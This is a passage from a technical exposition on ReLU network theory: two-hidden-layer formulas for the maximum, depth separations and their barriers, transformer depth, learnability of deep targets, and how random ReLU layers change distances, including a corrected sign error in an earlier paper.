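The order of the inputs doesn't affect their maximum, so the researchers averaged each candidate term over every ordering of the inputs. They then had to check a formula only for inputs sorted from smallest to largest. For sorted inputs, a pairwise maximum such as max(x₂, x₅) is x₅, and each candidate becomes a linear function plus some hinges. A formula is correct if all the hinges cancel and the linear parts add up to the largest input. These conditions are linear equations in the candidates' unknown weights, which a computer can solve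 exactly.

For five numbers, the solution used three of the 131 candidates. For twelve, it used 16,536 of about 12.3 million candidates and had to cancel about 1.5 million hinge directions. Thirteen numbers required more computing power than the researchers had. *Representing MAX functions using two-hidden-layer ReLU networks* (Wang and Basu, August 2026) gives different formulas, found independently, for five to eight numbers.

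The July formulas also work as parts of deeper networks. The table gives the largest number of inputs whose maximum each method can compute at a given depth.

| Hidden layers | Tree of pairs | Bakaev and colleagues | Search of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 12 |
| 3 | 8 | 11 | 72 |
| 4 | 16 | 29 | 432 |

The researchers conjectured that two hidden layers are always enough, the opposite of the 2021 conjecture. But a search handles one value of n at a time, and a bound that grows more slowly than the logarithm seemed to them "out of reach with current techniques". The general proof appeared three months later.

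### Turning functions into shapes

The proof translates the problem into geometry. A polytope is a shape with flat sides and no dents, such as a triangle or a cube, in any number of dimensions. The proof turns a maximum of linear functions into a polytope by plotting each function's coefficients as a point and taking the smallest polytope that contains all the points. For max(x₁, x₂, x₃), the points are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the polytope is a triangle. The maximum of four numbers gives a tetrahedron, and the maximum of n numbers gives a simplex, which has n corners and n − 1 dimensions.

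Each operation in the network corresponds to an operation on polytopes. Taking the maximum of two functions corresponds to forming the smallest convex shape that contains both of their polytopes. Adding two functions corresponds to forming the Minkowski sum of their polytopes, which is the set of all sums of a point from one and a point from the other.

The maximum of two linear functions therefore corresponds to a line segment. Adding two segments that point in different directions gives a parallelogram, and adding more gives a parallelepiped, its counterpart in higher dimensions. One hidden layer can produce these shapes. A second layer can take the maximum of a parallelepiped and a single point, which gives a pyramid with the parallelepiped as its base. The proof has to build a simplex from such pyramids.

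Cutting a shape into pieces requires no extra layers. If a flat cut divides a polytope into pieces A and B that share a face C, the function for the whole is the function for A plus the function for B minus the function for C. For example, max(0, 2x) corresponds to the segment from 0 to 2. Cutting it at 1 gives

max(0, 2x) = max(0, x) + max(x, 2x) − x.

The network can compute all the pieces side by side and combine them in the output layer.

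Bakaev and colleagues derived the formula for five numbers from such a cut. They sliced a tetrahedron along two planes into four identical pyramids with rhombic bases. Joining each pyramid to a fifth corner in a new dimension gives the terms P₁ to P₄, and the other five terms account for the faces that these pieces share.

### Building a simplex from pyramids

Brunck and colleagues prove the result for n numbers by induction, using the result for fewer than n. Any polytope with at most n − 2 dimensions can be cut into simplices with at most n − 1 corners, which two hidden layers can already handle. The proof can therefore ignore these polytopes, and any sum of them, until the end. For n = 3, this includes parallelograms, because each is a sum of two segments.

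One of their two proofs starts by enlarging the simplex by a factor of n and cutting it along planes through its centre, parallel to its faces. When n = 3, the simplex is a triangle, and three lines through the centre of the enlarged triangle divide it into three triangles of the original size and three parallelograms. For any n, the cuts produce n copies of the original simplex, and every other piece is a sum of lower-dimensional shapes.

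Brunck and colleagues give each piece a positive or negative whole-number weight and show that the weighted pieces match a collection of pyramids with plus and minus signs. To check this, they take a typical point in the enlarged simplex and count the pyramids that contain it, with their signs. This amounts to counting walks whose steps are the point's coordinates in different orders. The signs cancel every walk except those that go up whenever they are below a certain level and down whenever they are above it. The number of these "thermostat walks" gives the right weight for each piece.

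Each of the n copies of the simplex has weight (n − 1)!, apart from a sign, so their total weight is n!, apart from that sign. Dividing by n! expresses one simplex in terms of pyramids and lower-dimensional leftovers, which completes the induction.

The other proof constructs a simplex from its boundary using homology, a branch of algebra used to determine when a closed surface can be filled in. AI models contributed substantially to both proofs. For the proof that uses thermostat walks, the researchers supplied the outline, and Claude Opus 5.5 worked through small cases, found patterns and proposed the concrete construction. Claude also wrote a version of this proof that Lean verified.

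### Why the integer-weight results still hold

The theorem doesn't contradict the proof that integer weights require logarithmic depth, because the new networks use fractional weights. Without its factor of ½, the formula for five numbers has only integer weights and computes twice the maximum with two hidden layers, but no integer weight in the output layer can halve that result.

Averkov and colleagues showed that two hidden layers can compute the maximum of n numbers only if every prime p with p² < n divides the denominator of some weight. For 100 numbers, these primes are 2, 3, 5 and 7. The construction divides by 100!, a 158-digit multiple of all four.

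These denominators determine the precision the weights need. Brunck and colleagues prove that the number of bits grows no faster than some fixed power of n, while the primes alone force it to grow at least roughly as √n. The proof by homology can replace division by n! with division by numbers of the form 2ᵏ − 1. This also fits the bound, because every odd prime p divides 2ᵖ⁻¹ − 1.

Depth still matters for exact representation if we allow only the weights that computers ordinarily store. Standard floating-point formats store fractions whose denominators are powers of two, and 3 divides no power of two. Averkov and colleagues' bound with p = 3 therefore applies, so the maximum of ten numbers needs at least three hidden layers, and the required depth grows with n. Bakaev and colleagues' networks use only such weights and have at most one more layer than the minimum. Rounding a weight such as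 1/3 to a nearby binary fraction may change the output only slightly, but the network then no longer represents the maximum exactly.

### The price of using only two layers

Zimmermann (2026), in *Two Hidden Layers Suffice*, started from an unpublished outline of the proof by Brunck and colleagues and found a construction with explicit widths, which Lean also verified. For N numbers, the first hidden layer has

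N(N − 1)/2 + N + 1

units. Most of them compare two inputs, and the rest help carry the inputs themselves forward. The second hidden layer has

3ᴺ⁻²·C_N − N(N − 1) + 2

units. C_N counts caterpillars, which are trees made of a central path with extra leaves attached to it. Each caterpillar describes one pyramid. The factor 3ᴺ⁻² arises because the construction also uses faces of the pyramids, and each of a caterpillar's N − 2 edges can play one of three roles in choosing a face. For five numbers C_N is 360, so the second layer has 27·360 − 20 + 2 = 9,702 units.

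The first layer's width grows as N², and the second's is at most 2 to a power of order N log N. Following the induction of Brunck and colleagues directly would give 2 to a power of order N². The tree of pairwise maxima is much smaller, with three units for each comparison and two to carry forward each number left unpaired in a round.

| Numbers | Zimmermann, first layer | Zimmermann, second layer | Tree, all layers | Hidden layers in tree |
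|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11 | 314 | 9 | 2 |
| 5 | 16 | 9,702 | 16 | 3 |
| 10 | 56 | about 1.25 trillion | 31 | 4 |

Representing a function of 784 pixels may require taking the maximum of 785 numbers. The tree does this with fewer than 2,400 units in ten hidden layers, while Zimmermann's formula gives a second layer whose width is a number about 2,500 digits long. Zimmermann also notes that computing that network's weights is impractical for large N. An arbitrary function can take many such maxima. According to Bakaev and colleagues, the best upper bound on the number of maxima that Wang and Sun's theorem requires is of order pᵈ⁺¹, where d is the number of inputs and p is the number of different affine functions that make up the function.

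These widths come from one construction, and smaller networks may exist. For four numbers, the tree already has two hidden layers and needs only nine units. For five, the formula of Bakaev and colleagues can be computed with 21 units in the first hidden layer and 11 in the second if its terms share units. Ten of the 21 carry the five inputs forward, and the other 11 compute the inner maxima. The second layer needs one hinge for each of the nine terms and two units to carry the linear part.

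The first layer cannot shrink much further. Safran (2026), in *A Depth Hierarchy for Computing the Maximum in ReLU Networks*, had proved that width must grow faster than the number of inputs at small fixed depths. Zimmermann, extending a result by Lu, proves that the first of two hidden layers needs at least N(N − 1)/2 − ⌊4N/3⌋ units. For ten numbers, this is 32 units, compared with 56 in the construction. Zimmermann found no lower bound for the second layer that grows with N, so it is still unclear whether a network with two hidden layers must be so much larger than the tree.

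## What depth saves in size, and whether training can collect the saving

In October 2026, Brunck and colleagues proved that two hidden layers can represent any function a deeper ReLU network computes. A third layer is therefore useful only if it makes the network smaller or easier to train. For some functions, theorists have proved that extra layers exponentially reduce the number of units needed, a result called a depth separation. This guarantees that a small deep network exists, but not that gradient descent can find it.

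### A sawtooth from twenty units

Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, built a separation from the triangle map

T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2).

The tent map rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1/2, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. Applying it repeatedly to 0.3, for instance, gives 0.6, then 0.8, then 0.4. The map folds the unit interval in half and stretches the result to full length, so the graph has two triangles after two applications and four after three. After k applications, it is a sawtooth with 2ᵏ straight pieces.

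Each application takes one hidden layer of two units, because the factors 2 and −4 can be included in the next layer's weights. The whole sawtooth takes 2k units. A network with one input and one hidden layer gains at most one breakpoint per unit, so it needs at least 2ᵏ − 1 units. For k = 10, the deep network has 20 units, while the network with one hidden layer needs at least 1,023. Networks of intermediate depth can make several folds in each layer. The table gives sizes that are enough for the sawtooth with 1,024 pieces.

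| Hidden layers | Units per layer | Units in total | Weights and biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 3,073 |
| 2 | 32 | 64 | 1,153 |
| 5 | 4 | 20 | 93 |
| 10 | 2 | 20 | 61 |

Most of the saving in units comes from the second layer, but a sawtooth with more pieces needs more layers to keep the network small. Telgarsky's earlier paper, *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (2015), explains why. Adding functions with p and q pieces gives at most p + q pieces, while composing them can give pq. A network with l hidden layers of width m therefore has at most (2m)ˡ pieces. A sawtooth with 2¹⁰⁰ pieces takes 100 hidden layers of two units each, but a network with five hidden layers would need at least 524,288 units per layer.

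A shallow network can't even approximate the sawtooth well unless it is very wide. A sawtooth with 1,024 pieces crosses the level 1/2 once on each piece. A network with 100 units in one hidden layer has at most 101 pieces, so it crosses that level at most 101 times. Between crossings, the network's output stays on one side of 1/2 while the sawtooth keeps changing sides, so the output is on the wrong side about half the time. By counting these mismatches, Telgarsky's method shows that the average error is at least 0.1. Always answering 1/2 gives an average error of 0.25, so the 100 units can improve on that only modestly.

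In its general form, the theorem gives, for every k, a function that a network with 2k³ + 8 narrow layers can compute, but that no network with at most k layers and 2ᵏ units can approximate with an average error below 1/64. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states a version in which the deep network needs only on the order of k² layers.

The sawtooth is an extreme target, however, because its slope is 2ᵏ. With k = 10, moving the input by less than a thousandth can take the output from 0 to 1. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) measures a network's size by the magnitude of its weights instead of the number of units, and finds that the advantage of depth then disappears. By that measure, the size of a network that computes the sawtooth grows exponentially with k at any depth. If we shrink the triangle map to T/6 to keep the weights small, its output never gets past the first fold,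 so repeating it produces a smaller triangle with no new teeth.

### One hidden layer against two

Eldan and Shamir (2015), in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, based a depth separation on the number of inputs, d, without using such steep slopes. Their function depends only on the input's distance from the origin. It is close to 1 on some thin spherical shells and close to −1 on others, in an irregular pattern, and the number of shells grows as d².

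Two hidden layers with width proportional to d^(19/4) can approximate this function. The squared distance is x₁² + … + x_d², so the first layer approximates each square with hinges, and the second approximates the pattern of shells as a function of their sum. With one hidden layer, the width must grow exponentially with d to bring the mean squared error below a certain constant. This holds for ReLU, the sigmoid and other common non-linearities, however large the weights are.

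The proof uses the Fourier transform, which breaks a function into waves. A unit in a single hidden layer varies along only one direction, so all its waves point along one line. Averaging the error over the inputs widens that line into a narrow tube. The target is the same in every direction, so its waves point in all directions, and many have high frequencies. At high frequencies, each tube covers a share of the directions that shrinks exponentially with d. A network with one hidden layer therefore needs exponentially many units to cover all directions, although a modest number would be enough in two dimensions.

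How much size depth saves also depends on the inputs over which the error is averaged. *Every Layer Counts* (Safran, 2026) cites a proof by Hsu and colleagues for inputs spread evenly over a cube with coordinates between −1 and 1. For these inputs, one hidden layer can approximate any function of bounded slope to any fixed accuracy, with a width that grows only as a power of the input dimension d.

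### What further layers save

The maximum of d numbers is a more ordinary function, with a slope of at most 1. In January 2026 Safran proved that a network computing it exactly with h hidden layers, where h is at least 2, needs a width of at least

0.1 · d^(1 + 1/(2^(h−1) − 1)).

The exponent is 2 for two hidden layers, 4/3 for three and 8/7 for four. For a million numbers, the bound is 100 billion units with two hidden layers and 10 million with three. The tree of pairwise maxima needs 20 hidden layers, but none needs more than 1.5 million units. The bound applies only when d is very large for the depth. With four hidden layers, d must be at least about 4.3 billion.

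The maximum has a crease for each pair of inputs, where the two tie for the largest value. If the first layer is too narrow, Pál Turán's theorem about graphs guarantees a group of inputs for which this layer produces none of these creases. Setting all the other inputs to very negative numbers then locks every first-layer unit on or off, so the layer becomes affine and can be merged into the next. This leaves a network with one fewer hidden layer that computes the maximum of the group. Repeating the process eventually leaves one hidden layer computing the maximum of three numbers, which is impossible.

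*Every Layer Counts*, from August 2026, uses a similar merging argument to prove an exponential saving at every depth. For any number h of hidden layers, Safran constructs a function of d inputs that a network with h + 1 hidden layers can compute with a width proportional to d⁴. Any network with h hidden layers and a width of at most 2ᵈ/(2dh) has a mean squared error of at least 1/24 on this function. With 50 inputs and three hidden layers, that limit is about 3.8 trillion. Always outputting 1/2 gives an error of 1/12, so a network of that width can at best halve the error.

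The construction starts with a single tent function, which no affine map can match. One additional hidden layer makes 2ᵈ small copies of the tent, placed so that no hyperplane touches more than d of them. In a shallower network computing the same function, each first-layer unit can therefore bend on at most d copies. If that first layer is narrow, it is affine on nearly all the copies. On those copies it merges with the next layer, so a network with one fewer layer would have to compute the original tent. Repeating the copying step gives the function for the next depth.

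Safran also proves a separation for exact representation, using a function of d inputs on an ordinary cube, with a slope of at most 2√d. A network with three hidden layers can represent this function with a width proportional to d⁴, but a network with two needs at least 2ᵈ⁻¹/d units in its first layer, which is more than 11 trillion for 50 inputs. Brunck and colleagues later settled a question that was still open when Safran wrote, proving that two hidden layers can represent every function that three can, but Safran's bound shows that the two-layer network is sometimes too large to build.

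### Why theorists struggled to separate greater depths

For a decade after the results of Telgarsky and of Eldan and Shamir, nobody proved an exponential separation between two fixed depths where the shallower network had more than one hidden layer. Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Neural Networks with Small Weights and Depth-Separation Barriers*, explained part of the difficulty by linking the problem to threshold circuits. These are networks with binary inputs in which every unit, including the output, equals 1 if its weighted sum exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise.

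Vardi and Shamir start with a ReLU network of fixed depth and moderate width and build a somewhat deeper one that approximates the same function with small weights. Most of the new network's layers act as a threshold circuit. If a shallower circuit could replace it, the ReLU network could be shallower too. Proving that a function needs many ReLU layers would therefore also prove that some problem needs many layers of threshold units. For each ReLU depth separation, the table lists the threshold circuits that it would prove weaker than deeper ones.

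| Hidden layers in the shallower ReLU network | Hidden layers in the threshold circuit |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1, with weights of any size |
| 4 | 2 |
| 5 or more | 3 or more |

All of these are open problems, and the last row has a further obstacle. Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich observed in 1997 that most known proofs of circuit limits find an efficiently testable property that many functions have but none computed by the circuits do. Such a test would also distinguish truly random functions from pseudorandom ones, which are easy to compute but look random. Researchers believe that some functions computed by threshold circuits with three hidden layers are pseudorandom. If they are right, a proof of this kind cannot work for those circuits.

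The link requires nearly all inputs to lie within a distance of the origin that grows only as a power of d. Safran's hierarchy avoids the link because its copies of the tent have to be exponentially small, and enlarging them until the slope is 1 moves all the inputs exponentially far from the origin. It is still unknown whether a comparable hierarchy exists for inputs within the required distance. Vardi and Shamir also showed that functions of the distance from the origin, or of a single input variable, can't settle this question, because two hidden layers are about as powerful as any larger fixed number for such functions.

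*Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (Krishnan and Mossel, 2026) avoids the obstacle in another way, by requiring exact real-valued outputs. The paper's function assigns a prime to each input and multiplies the square roots of the primes whose inputs are 1, so (1, 0, 1) gives √2·√5 = √10. A narrow network with about n layers can compute it for n inputs. In any ReLU network, the output is a sum of fixed numbers, one for each path through open gates. No output of this function is a combination of the others with rational coefficients, so the network needs about 2ⁿ paths. With 100 inputs and ten layers, that takes a width of roughly 1,000. But the function becomes easy for shallow threshold circuits if its output is rounded, even to a very large number of digits. Krishnan and Mossel show that proving a similar theorem for yes-or-no outputs would solve a long-standing problem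 about those circuits.

### Depth in transformers

Theorists need separate arguments for transformers because they contain attention. Some of the results are unconditional. *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (2025) proves that for every k, some problem is solvable with k transformer layers but not with k − 1. The theorem covers transformers that round their numbers to a fixed precision outside attention. The proof translates these transformers into C-RASP, a small programming language that works by counting symbols in the text. In experiments, the theory closely predicted how many layers transformers needed for problems with particular chains of dependencies.

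*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) examines depth-first search, which follows one route through a network of N points until it reaches a dead end and then backs up. To choose the next point, a single attention layer must deliver on the order of N² bits to one position. With two layers, on the order of N log N bits per layer are enough. For 1,000 points, that is about 10,000 bits per layer instead of about a million, ignoring constants. More layers also let the model look exponentially further ahead. The bound measures attention's capacity (heads times vector length times precision), and the paper claims no saving in parameters or running time.

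*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) proves that fixing some of the inputs can make a whole layer removable, much as in Safran's proofs. It uses this to derive a minimum number of intermediate steps that a model must write out before it can answer. The result is also unconditional, but it applies to models in which each attention head reads from only one position, whereas attention heads in ordinary language models combine information from many positions.

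Other limits depend on an unproved assumption. Threshold circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can simulate a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision. The problems such circuits can solve form a class called TC⁰. Complexity theorists believe, but have not proved, that TC⁰ is smaller than another class, NC¹, which includes evaluating logical formulas with nested brackets. If they are right, no such transformer of moderate size can evaluate arbitrarily long formulas in a single pass.

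### Why gradient descent misses the sawtooth

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?*, found that for some functions, the property that makes shallow networks fail also makes the training of deep networks fail. They used the Cantor set, which comes from removing the middle third of an interval, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on. The network has to distinguish points in the remaining pieces from points in the gaps.

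After ten rounds the remaining pieces cover only 1.7% of the original interval, so the random starting weights rarely put a breakpoint inside one. If the gap examples all come from the last and smallest gaps, every example lies in a piece where the network is affine. Each of these gaps is in the middle of its piece, so an affine function has the same average on both classes. The gradient over the whole distribution is then exactly zero, and gradient descent never changes the weights. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz prove that this is likely once the number of rounds is large compared with the logarithm of the network's size.

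Learning is much easier when the gap examples are spread over all the rounds, because a shallow network can get the large gaps right and training can improve on that. In experiments with a two-dimensional version, deeper networks did better than shallow ones on examples spread this way, and wide networks of depth 5 (counting the output layer) made almost no errors. Accuracy fell sharply as more examples came from the small gaps. With another fractal, the Sierpinski triangle, the shift toward small gaps made no difference to wide networks, possibly because that problem has fewer pieces.

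In *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks*, Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2021) extended the argument to other functions. They assume that no network with two hidden layers, even a very wide one, can predict the labels, which are 1 or −1, noticeably better than a trivial guess.

1. At the start of training, the gradient for a weight is, apart from its sign, the average over all inputs of the label times the output's sensitivity to that weight.
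2. With standard starting weights, this sensitivity changes only gradually from one input to the next.
3. A network with two hidden layers can approximate any function that changes gradually. If the sensitivity were noticeably correlated with the labels, such a network could therefore beat the trivial guess.
4. By assumption none can, so every part of the gradient is tiny. A step hardly changes the weights, the same reasoning applies to the next step, and the loss stays near its starting value for any practical number of steps.

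A version of Telgarsky's sawtooth meets the assumption. It divides the unit interval into 2ⁿ stripes with alternating labels. Suppose the network's sensitivity to some weight equals the input x. Neighbouring stripes have nearly equal sensitivities and opposite labels, so their contributions to the gradient almost cancel. The average contribution has size 1/2,048 with 2¹⁰ stripes and about 4·10⁻¹⁶ with 2⁵⁰. Malach and colleagues note that rescaling such a small gradient would not help on a real computer, where it is practically zero.

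The theorem covers only training with the exact gradient over all possible inputs, while ordinary training uses samples. According to Malach and colleagues, training on one example at a time can in principle imitate any efficient learning algorithm, so a similar theorem for it would need unproved assumptions. The proof requires a smooth non-linearity, though they expect it to extend to ReLU. It also assumes a fixed number of inputs and relies on targets that change extremely fast. The theorem does not cover Eldan and Shamir's function, which one hidden layer seems able to predict slightly better than a guess. Whether deeper networks can learn that function to high accuracy was left open.

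### Targets that reward depth and can be learned

Beating a trivial guess by a little is a low bar, and many functions pass it while still being hard for shallow networks to learn well. What matters is whether the easy part of the function helps with the rest. Staircase functions show how it can. With inputs of 1 and −1, take

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃.

The average of this function times x₁ is 1, so even a very simple model can detect the first term. Once a network has learned x₁, it needs to multiply by only one more input to get x₁x₂, and by one more to get x₁x₂x₃. The last product alone is a parity function, and if it is multiplied by any single input, or by any product of two inputs, the average is zero. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) describes staircases as a proposed model of what deep networks learn efficiently.

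Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, prove that gradient descent can learn random hierarchy models of any depth. Such a model starts with a label and replaces it with one of m possible strings of s symbols. It then replaces each symbol in the same way, until it has done this at L levels. No string can come from two different symbols, and the network has to recover the label from the final string.

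Researchers had earlier conjectured that the number of examples needed grows as mᴸ for a deep network and as m to the power sᴸ for a shallow one. With s = 2, m = 4 and three levels, these expressions are 64 and 65,536. Ren and colleagues prove that roughly mᴸ examples are enough for a convolutional network (one that applies the same weights to each part of the input) with L layers. Strings that come from the same symbol carry the same information about the label, so the first layer can learn from the labels alone to treat them alike. This shortens the input by a factor of s and leaves the next layer with a similar problem.

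The proof assumes that the network is trained one layer at a time and that its layout matches the hierarchy from the start. Ordinary training has neither advantage. The claim that shallow networks need vastly more examples is still a conjecture, based on simulations and informal arguments.

Results for other hierarchical functions are also incomplete. *The Computational Advantage of Depth* (2025) analyses gradient descent on targets built in stages from many random inputs. *Deep Learning of Compositional Targets with Hierarchical Spectral Methods* (2026) credits the 2025 paper with showing that deep networks can learn such targets from far fewer examples than any shallow model. Ren and colleagues accept that the 2025 paper shows an advantage of two hidden layers over one, but describe its guarantee for greater depths as partial and conditional.

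## What one random layer does to distances and angles

Gradient descent starts from random weights, so its first steps depend on what a random network does to its inputs. *The Separation Capacity of Random Neural Networks* (Dirksen, Genzel and colleagues, 2021) gives two further reasons to study random networks. Architectures tend to rank in the same order before and after training, so engineers can compare designs without training them. Some practical methods also leave the hidden layers random and train only the output layer.

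Random weights are also easier to analyse, because a sum of many independent random numbers is highly predictable, while nobody can write a formula for the weights that training will produce. In *Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights*, Giryes, Sapiro and Bronstein (2015) compare analysing random weights with work on compressed sensing, which reconstructs a signal from a small number of measurements. Proofs about random measurements showed how many were necessary, and engineers later got better results by fitting the measurements to their data.

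A layer makes classification easier if it brings inputs from the same class closer together relative to inputs from different classes. Giryes and colleagues concluded that random ReLU layers tend to do this without training, and other researchers repeated the claim, but it rested on a sign error. The correct formula shows that a random layer shrinks distances the most between inputs separated by large angles, which usually makes the classes harder to separate.

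### Why random linear maps nearly preserve distances

Let M be a matrix with m rows whose entries are independent Gaussian draws with mean 0 and variance 1/m. Each entry of Mx is a random weighted sum of the entries of x, and its square averages |x|²/m, where |x| is the length of x. The squared length of Mx is the sum of these m squares, so it averages |x|². When m is large, the squares' deviations from their average mostly cancel. With 1,000 rows, the squared length of Mx typically differs from |x|² by about 4.5%.

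Since Mx − My = M(x − y), the distance between two inputs is just as predictable. This kind of map is called a random projection, even when M doesn't reduce the number of dimensions.

M has to approximately preserve the distances between all pairs of points in a data set at once. Large errors are so rare that the number of rows required grows only with the logarithm of the number of points, so going from a thousand points to a million roughly doubles it. This is the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma of 1984, and it holds however many dimensions the original data have.

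#### Gaussian mean width

A class of images may contain infinitely many possible inputs, so we need another way to measure how large a data set is in effect. Let g be a vector of independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1. The width of a set K along g is the largest value of g·(x − y) for any two points x and y in K. The Gaussian mean width is the average over all draws of g:

ω(K) = average of max g·(x − y).

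| Data set | Gaussian mean width |
|---|---|
| Two points at distance 1 | 0.8 |
| A million points in a ball of radius 1 | at most about 10.5 |
| A ball of radius 1 in 10 dimensions | about 6.2 |
| A ball of radius 1 in 784 dimensions | about 56 |

The squared width ω² of a ball is proportional to its number of dimensions, so ω² can serve as a measure of a set's effective dimension. A collection of 784-pixel images that varied along only ten directions would have the width of a ten-dimensional set. Giryes and colleagues give the example of data from L Gaussian clusters, each with k dimensions, and the width of that data is of order √(k + log L).

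With this measure, the guarantee for random linear maps extends to infinite sets. In the form that Dirksen and colleagues use, M changes every distance in K by at most t, with probability at least 1 − η, if its number of rows is at least a constant times

(ω(K)² + D²·log(2/η))/t²,

where D is the largest distance between two points in K. The number of pixels does not appear in this formula.

### What the pattern of active units reveals

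Giryes and colleagues study the layer ReLU(Mx), with no biases. Their first theorem concerns its activation pattern. Each unit switches on or off at a random hyperplane through the origin. The chance that it separates two inputs is θ/180°, where θ is the angle between them at the origin. For two inputs 36° apart, about 20% of the units are therefore on for one input and off for the other. In a layer of 1,000 units, that is about 200, give or take 13, so counting them gives a good estimate of the angle.

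The theorem extends this to all pairs in a set K of inputs of length 1. With high probability, the share of units that differ matches the angle, expressed as a fraction of 180°, with an error of at most

δ = C·ω(K)^(1/3)/m^(1/6),

where C is an unspecified constant. The bound improves slowly, since halving δ takes 64 times as many units.

If two inputs have the same activation pattern, the share of units that differ is zero, so the inputs must be close together. A wide random layer therefore cuts the data into small cells. Counting linear regions is not enough to establish this, because a layer can have many regions even if those near the data are large.

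Small cells also make it possible to recover the input from the layer's output. The second theorem guarantees a procedure that does this for inputs of length 1, with an error of order ω(K)/√m. The proof comes from one-bit compressed sensing, which reconstructs signals using only the signs of random measurements.

An active ReLU unit outputs its exact weighted sum, not just the sign, so it gives one linear equation for the input. With 784 pixels and 2,000 random units, about 1,000 units are active, which is enough to solve for every pixel exactly. A network's last layer may be much too narrow for this. Giryes and colleagues note that recovery requires a number of outputs proportional to the data's effective dimension, while a classifier may have only one output per class.

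### How ReLU changes the distance between two inputs

The activation pattern gives the angle between two inputs, but the next layer receives the actual outputs, so we also need the distance between those. Take one unit with weights w, and let a = w·x and b = w·y be its weighted sums for the two inputs. It contributes (ReLU(a) − ReLU(b))² to the squared output distance, which expands to

ReLU(a)² + ReLU(b)² − 2·ReLU(a)·ReLU(b).

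1. The sum a is positive half the time, and ReLU(a)² is zero otherwise. The first term therefore averages |x|²/(2m), and the second averages |y|²/(2m).
2. The product in the last term is non-zero only if a and b are both positive. Only the part of w that lies in the plane containing x, y and the origin affects a and b. This part has an average squared length of 2/m, and all its directions are equally likely. Both sums are positive for a range of directions that spans 180° − θ. Averaging over that range gives |x||y|(sin θ + (π − θ)·cos θ)/(2πm), with θ in radians.
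3. Adding up all m units gives an average squared output distance of

½|x|² + ½|y|² − |x||y|(sin θ + (π − θ)·cos θ)/π.

Because |x − y|² = |x|² + |y|² − 2|x||y|cos θ, this equals

½|x − y|² − |x||y|(sin θ − θ·cos θ)/π.

The last term is zero when the angle is zero and grows with the angle. The table gives the results for inputs of length 1. The last column gives the ratio we would get by adding that term, as the original theorem did, instead of subtracting it.

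| Angle before | Angle after | Squared distance before | Squared distance after | Ratio | Ratio with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 28° | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 60° | 52° | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| 90° | 71° | 2.00 | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| 120° | 84° | 3.00 | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 180° | 90° | 4.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Two nearby inputs activate almost the same half of the units. Those units preserve the difference between the inputs and the other half lose it, so the squared distance falls by half. As the angle grows, more units are active for only one of the inputs. If such a unit's sums for the two inputs are 2 and −1, ReLU changes them to 2 and 0, which reduces the difference from 3 to 2. At 180°, ReLU halves the difference at every unit, which leaves a quarter of the squared distance.

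The scale of the weights does not affect this comparison. Doubling their variance, as standard initialization does to compensate for ReLU, doubles every ratio. Squared distances then stay almost the same at small angles and halve between opposite inputs. This fits the earlier result that random ReLU networks roughly preserve the length of a curve. Neighbouring points on the curve keep their distances because the angles between them are tiny, even as the curve's far ends move closer together.

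### The sign error and its correction

In the original paper, the third theorem had a plus sign before the angle term. If that were right, distances would shrink most at small angles. Inputs from the same class usually have smaller angles between them than inputs from different classes, so Giryes and colleagues concluded that random layers help classification by shrinking distances more within classes than between them. They subtitled the paper "A Universal Classification Strategy?"

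Suppose two inputs from the same class are 30° apart and two from different classes are 90° apart, all of length 1. Before the layer, the squared distance between the classes is 7.5 times the squared distance within the class. The layer lowers this ratio to 5.7. With the plus sign, the formula would wrongly predict a rise to 8.9.

Gulcu and Güngör (2019), in *Comments on "Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights"*, traced the mistake to a missing factor of −2 in the term for the product of the two outputs. Opposite inputs show the error. If y = −x, then b = −a, and ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a) = a. The squared output distance is therefore |Mx|², which is about 1 for an input of length 1, whereas the original formula gives 3.

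Gulcu and Güngör also point out that the original paper's experiments contradicted its theorem. In a random network processing CIFAR-10 images, the distance from an image to the nearest image of another class tended to shrink, and the distance to the farthest one of its own class tended to grow.

In *Correction* (2020), Giryes, Sapiro and Bronstein agreed that one formula was wrong and argued that the error affects only one claim. That claim mattered because the case for random networks as universal classifiers depended on it. Gulcu and Güngör quote six papers from 2017 and 2018, including a survey Giryes co-wrote, that repeat or draw on the idea that random weights help with classification. These papers came out before the correction, so their readers may not learn that the claim is false.

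#### The corrected bounds

With the right sign, the squared output distance lies between

¼|x − y|² − δ and ½|x − y|² + δ

for every pair of inputs in the data, with high probability. The original bounds were ½ and 1 instead of ¼ and ½. The upper bound holds because the formula subtracts a term that is never negative. For the lower bound, Gulcu and Güngör show that (sin θ − θ·cos θ)/π is never more than (1 − cos θ)/2. Putting this larger value into the formula leaves

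¼|x − y|² + ¼(|x| − |y|)²,

which is at least ¼|x − y|².

If |x − y|² is less than four times the error δ, the lower bound is negative, so it doesn't rule out two very close inputs giving the same output. Reducing δ takes a wider layer, because the theorem requires m to be at least a constant times ω(K)⁴/δ⁴, or roughly k² units for data with k effective dimensions. (A remark in the paper gives the condition with ω² instead, but the proof requires the fourth power.) Dirksen and colleagues later proved a stronger result on how random ReLU layers preserve distances.

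#### What remains of the original theory

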